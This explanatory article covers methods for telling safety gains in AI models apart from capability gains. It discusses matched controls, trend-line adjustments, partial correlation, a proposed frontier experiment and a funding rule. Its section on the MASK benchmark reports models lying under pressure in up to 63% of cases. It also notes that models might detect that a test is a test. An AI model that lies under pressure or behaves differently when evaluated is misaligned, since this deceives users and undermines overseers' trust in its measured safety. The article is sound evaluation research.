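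*Alignment Pretraining* had a similar control. One model received extra synthetic documents about good AI behaviour and another received extra synthetic documents about bad AI behaviour, so extra training can't explain why the first chose the misaligned option far less often.

The control's training text should also match the safety data in quality. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models that received safety data early in pretraining did slightly better on capability benchmarks. The researchers attribute the gain to the high quality of the synthetic text, so it may not be an example of performance-enhancing safety. A control model trained on equally well-written text about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would show whether the safety content contributed to the gain.

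A matched comparison can isolate a change in cost if the versions are about equally safe. *SafeRI* (2026) comes close to this with a model that processes images and text. Its method recognises risky moments while the model is writing and corrects the output only then. *SafeRI* compares this method with correcting throughout and with ordinary preference training (DPO).

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Safety | General ability | Loss of general ability |
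|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6 | 67.9 | |
| SafeRI | 88.9 | 67.6 | 0.2 |
| Correction always on | 89.4 | 60.4 | 7.4 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 45.0 | 22.9 |

SafeRI and DPO reach almost the same safety score, so the difference in their losses is a difference in cost. DPO's loss is suspiciously large, and better settings might reduce it. There is no sign of a higher ceiling in this comparison, since the version with the correction always on is slightly safer. Another model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 90.1 on safety, but the researchers rightly treat it only as a reference point because its base model is different and its training data is private.

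Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if a loss of capability shows up as a loss of safety on the safety test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on harmless tasks with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They compared this with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the added weights to preserve earlier safety training. In the table, accuracy is measured on the fine-tuning task, and each version is the most accurate one they found.

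| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-8B, science with reasoning | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-4B, multiple-choice school science | 86.9% | 85.9% | 48.7% | 5.8% |

Much of SafeLoRA's 43-point improvement in the last row may come from keeping the model able to write sentences. The multiple-choice task had taught models to answer with a single letter, and they often did the same when asked for something harmful. The automated judge labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether the answers are coherent.

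The measured change in safety also depended on the test. After ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

### Measuring the gain beyond the trend

Researchers often can't retrain a model without the technique and have only a collection of finished models. They can still fit a trend to the models trained without the technique and measure how far a model trained with it lies above that trend.

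Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for image classifiers facing new kinds of photographs. In their example, one classifier gets 80% right on the standard test and 75% on the new pictures. Another gets 90% and 76%. The second does better on the new pictures, but much of its advantage could come from being more accurate in general. They define effective robustness as

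ρ = accuracy on the new pictures − β(accuracy on the standard pictures),

where β is the accuracy on new pictures that ordinary classifiers with the same standard accuracy tend to have. Suppose β(80%) is 69% and β(90%) is 82%. The first classifier then has an effective robustness of +6 points and the second −6.

To estimate β, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy *x* to ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and fitted a straight line. The conversion stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%. On a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, the line predicted the accuracy of 78 ordinary classifiers almost perfectly.

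They then tested 204 classifiers, 86 of which used a method meant to increase robustness. Most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness to natural changes in the pictures. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but at best it reduced the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet pictures only from 8.6 points to 7.5. One classifier trained on 300 times the usual amount of data was slightly below the line.

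A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a classifier worse. One test scored each classifier by its worst answer across nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained classifiers averaged 6.7 points above the line that predicts accuracy on this test from standard accuracy. Yet those built on the ResNet-50 network were 8.5 points less accurate on the test than the same network without adversarial training. The training had lowered their standard accuracy so much that the line predicted even worse results. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in accuracy on the test between a classifier with the technique and the same one without it, and a useful technique should improve both measures.

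Partial correlation applies the same idea to rankings. To find out whether two safety benchmarks agree for reasons other than capability, Wang and colleagues took three steps in their audit of agent benchmarks:

1. Rank the models on each safety benchmark and on capability.
2. Use the capability ranks to predict the ranks on each safety benchmark, and keep the prediction errors.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors.

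For ordinary correlations, the result is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ₖ*r*₂ₖ) / √((1 − *r*₁ₖ²)(1 − *r*₂ₖ²)),

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and *r*₁ₖ and *r*₂ₖ are their correlations with capability. If two safety benchmarks have a correlation of 70% with each other and 80% with capability, the partial correlation is only 17%. Most of their agreement then comes from capability.

The adjustment removes only the capability that researchers measure. Wang and colleagues used tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning, which may miss an agent's skill at using tools. The adjustment also needs many models. After adjusting for capability, the study found no clear link between three safety scores and success at simulated retail tasks. But with about 20 models, it could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 62% or more.

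### A worked example and its pitfalls

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerability by substantially more than growing capability alone would predict. A trend line can quantify such a claim.

Suppose that, across ordinary models, each extra point of capability comes with half a point of safety. A model on this trend scores 60 on capability and 50 on safety. After its developers apply a technique, it scores 64 on capability and 58 on safety. The trend predicts a safety gain of 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. The actual gain is 8 points, so the other 6 are differential safety progress.

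The 6 points estimate the technique's own effect only if the slope describes what happens when capability rises and nothing else changes. The slope may also reflect differences in safety training. If the more capable models came from companies that also did more safety training, capability alone might add nothing, and all 8 points would be due to the technique. If the weaker models had received more safety training instead, the true effect of capability could be 1.5 safety points per capability point, leaving only 2 points for the technique.

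Whether to subtract the effect of the extra capability also depends on where that capability came from. Subtracting it is right if the capability came from additional ordinary training. But if the technique itself raised capability by 4 points, it also caused the 2 points that the trend explains, and its effect is the full 8 points that a matched comparison would show. The 6 points would measure only how much safer the model is than others of its new capability.

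The slope also depends on which models the researchers choose. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on applying human rights to people's lives, scores models on capability and avoiding harm. The last column shows how much of the 8-point gain would remain if the slope between each pair of models applied to the example.

| Models compared | Change in capability | Change in harm avoidance | Slope | Gain left over |
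|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 | −0.13 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 | 0.18 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 | 0.09 | 7.7 |

A slope estimated from two models is very rough, and Wang and colleagues' audit found that even correlations across a larger group can change when researchers add new models.

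A poor choice of capability test can make a group of models look unusually safe. This happened with CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes them as having high effective robustness compared with models trained on ImageNet, and rules out training set size as the cause. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that some of this advantage came from the baseline test.

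Shi and colleagues trained CLIP models on YFCC, a large collection of captioned pictures, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet. The YFCC models looked more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when it was accuracy on a YFCC test. A model tends to do poorly on a baseline test unlike its training data, so the robustness predicted from that test is too low and the model seems to exceed expectations. The researchers therefore predicted robustness from both accuracies at once, and CLIP's advantage shrank. In a similar comparison between models trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models' average advantage on one test fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model trained mostly to use tools if they measured its capability only with knowledge questions.

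A technique can get a positive result while making the model less safe, as happened with the adversarially trained classifiers. If a technique moved the example model to a capability of 40 and a safety score of 46, the trend would predict a safety score of 40. The model would be 6 points above the line, as before, but its safety score would be 4 points lower than at the start.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's suggestion to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio" is less useful as a calculation, because the result depends on where each scale starts. In the example, the ratio rises from 50/60 = 0.83 to 58/64 = 0.91. But if the capability test has two options per question, guessing scores 50. If we count only the capability points above guessing, the ratio instead falls from 50/10 = 5.0 to 58/14 = 4.1.

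Dividing the safety gain by the capability gain avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the units. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss measuring reliability in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from 90% to 99% adds 9 percentage points and going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9, but each adds one nine. If each came with a one-point capability gain, the first improvement's ratio would be ten times the second's in percentage points but the same in nines. Reporting the safety and capability changes separately is safer.

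### Tests that cancel out capability

Researchers can avoid some of these adjustments by comparing a model with itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and treat accuracy as a capability. Calibration has its own measures, which partly remove the effect of accuracy. For honesty, the MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives without pressure.

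Each of its roughly 1,500 examples is about a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions to check that the answers are consistent. Another language model identifies the claim, if any, that each answer makes, and a fixed rule then compares the claims.

The true answer in this table is "above 5%".

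| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | Yes | No |
| Above | Below | Yes | Yes |
| Below | Below | No | No |
| Below | Above | No | Yes |

Learning the right answer changes a model's accuracy but not whether it contradicts itself. In the last row, the model's answer under pressure happens to be true, but it still counts as a lie under the rule because the model gave the opposite answer when asked neutrally.

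Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten whose figures they highlight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the fewest examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the most (63.0%). None of the leading models they show was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the original pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's result in 83.6% of cases.

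The MASK Benchmark also tests two techniques for making models more honest. Telling the model to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. Training the model's internal activity to look more like its activity when told to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Each comparison uses the same base model, and the test doesn't reward extra knowledge, so a capability gain is an unlikely explanation. But evasions don't count as lies, so a technique could raise the score by making a model more evasive.

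MASK's scores still depend partly on capability, because larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 60% of examples and a large one in 90%, and each lies in half of those cases. The small model lies in 30% of all examples and the large one in 45%, although they are equally likely to lie when they have a consistent belief. Counting only examples with a consistent belief would fix this, as Ren and colleagues do in one of their additional analyses.

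Later papers still use the test, including *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Other researchers have tried to measure a model's tendencies separately from its abilities. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour and found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, was also among the least safe.

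### An experiment to sort techniques into the three kinds

None of these controls alone can determine whether a technique reduces the cost of safety, raises the ceiling or improves capability. That requires the safety-capability frontier with and without the technique. An experiment could estimate it in five steps:

1. Choose a family of models in at least three sizes, and set failure-rate targets in advance, such as 2%, 1% and 0.1%.
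2. Apply the best existing techniques to each model, alone and together, increasing their strength until they stop helping.
3. Do the same with the new technique, both alone and combined with the existing ones.
4. Train a control model of each size with an equal amount of ordinary data and computation.
5. Let the developers adjust every system using one set of tests. Then have a separate team measure failures on tests the developers have never seen, along with capability, over-refusal and running costs.

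The results for one model size might look like this. Each number is the smallest change in capability, compared with the control, among the systems that met the target.

| Target failure rate | Existing techniques only | New technique also available |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −5 | −2 |
| 1% | −12 | −6 |
| 0.1% | Not reached | −15 |

The technique in the table raises the ceiling because it reaches a target that nothing else could. If the last row were "not reached" in both columns, the technique would only reduce cost. If a system with the new technique scored above zero and failed no more often than the control, the technique would also improve performance. The classification might differ between model sizes, and researchers should report any such difference instead of averaging across sizes.

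A technique needs to be tested at several strengths because a stronger setting isn't always safer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) changed the internal activity of reasoning models to make them safer. A strength of 2.0 worked best, weaker settings had little effect, and part of the benefit disappeared at 2.5. An evaluator who tried only one of the other settings could have dismissed a technique that worked.

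Unseen tests prevent developers from picking a lucky result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saved 20 versions of each fine-tuned model, and for one comparison selected the version with the lowest harmfulness score. If all 20 had a true failure rate of 6% and independent random errors on the 1,840 test questions, the lowest measured rate would still be about 5% on average. Testing the chosen version again on new questions would remove the advantage from luck. The separate team should also check whether the models detect that the new questions are a test.

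The strictest targets need large tests. A system has to pass about 3,000 independent cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. Training every combination of three model sizes, four strengths and three sets of techniques, with three repeats of each, takes 108 runs, which is realistic for small models but extremely expensive for the largest ones.

### Recent studies that come close

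*StepSafe* (2026) trains a language model to decide when to intervene for safety and compares the effect of this technique with the effect of a larger model. It uses the same data and settings for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Successful attacks | Usefulness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 33.3% | 64.1 | 28.5 |
| 8 billion, original | 22.7% | 63.6 | 35.9 |
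| 4 billion, StepSafe | 27.6% | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| 8 billion, StepSafe | 21.7% | 74.8 | 54.4 |

The technique raised the overall score by 24.5 points in the smaller model and 18.5 in the larger one, while doubling the size of the original model raised it by 7.4. Repeated training runs of the smaller model varied by less than a point, so chance can't explain the difference. But doubling the model's size reduced successful attacks more than the technique did, by 10.6 points compared with 5.7 in the smaller model and 1.0 in the larger one. Most of the improvement in the 8-billion-parameter model is therefore greater usefulness at nearly the same level of protection, which is closer to a cost reduction than to a higher safety ceiling.

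*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) varies both the model's size and the amount of training data. It introduces safety examples in stages and compares this with standard DPO, using safety tests that differ from the training data. With all the data, an 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 23.2% of the time after staged training and 58.5% after standard DPO. Accuracy was 62.1% and 61.0% respectively, so the safer model wasn't less capable on that measure. With staged training, the rate of harmful answers was 24.4% with half the data and 20.8% with three quarters, so more data of the same kind had nearly stopped helping. To tell whether staged training raises the safety ceiling or reaches the old one with fewer resources, the researchers would also need to push other techniques to their limits.

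Canale set fixed safety targets across several model sizes to measure how the effort needed by existing methods grows, not to compare a new technique with them. Canale notes that most similar studies use two to five model sizes or mix model families, and that they define a level of safety in different ways. Their results are therefore hard to combine into a single frontier. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) proposes, as future work, gradually increasing one kind of reinforcement learning within a fixed model family to see whether real safety changes as much as the score used in training.

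### A funding rule against safety as a by-product

At least one large funder has tried to exclude capability work that improves safety only incidentally. In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) programme offered $20 million in grants, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving performance on standard tasks. The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory. The National Science Foundation announced that these included a Harvard project to develop mathematical guarantees for generative AI.

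The rule would have excluded a plan to make a model safer just by making it larger, but not necessarily a technique that improved safety directly and capability as a side effect. Applicants also had to explain how they would validate their safety claims, and the largest projects had to run experiments on a real system. But the required sections of a proposal didn't include a measurement of capability or a comparison of the technique's safety gain with the gain that capability alone would bring. The programme's last deadline was in January 2024, and the call for proposals is now archived.
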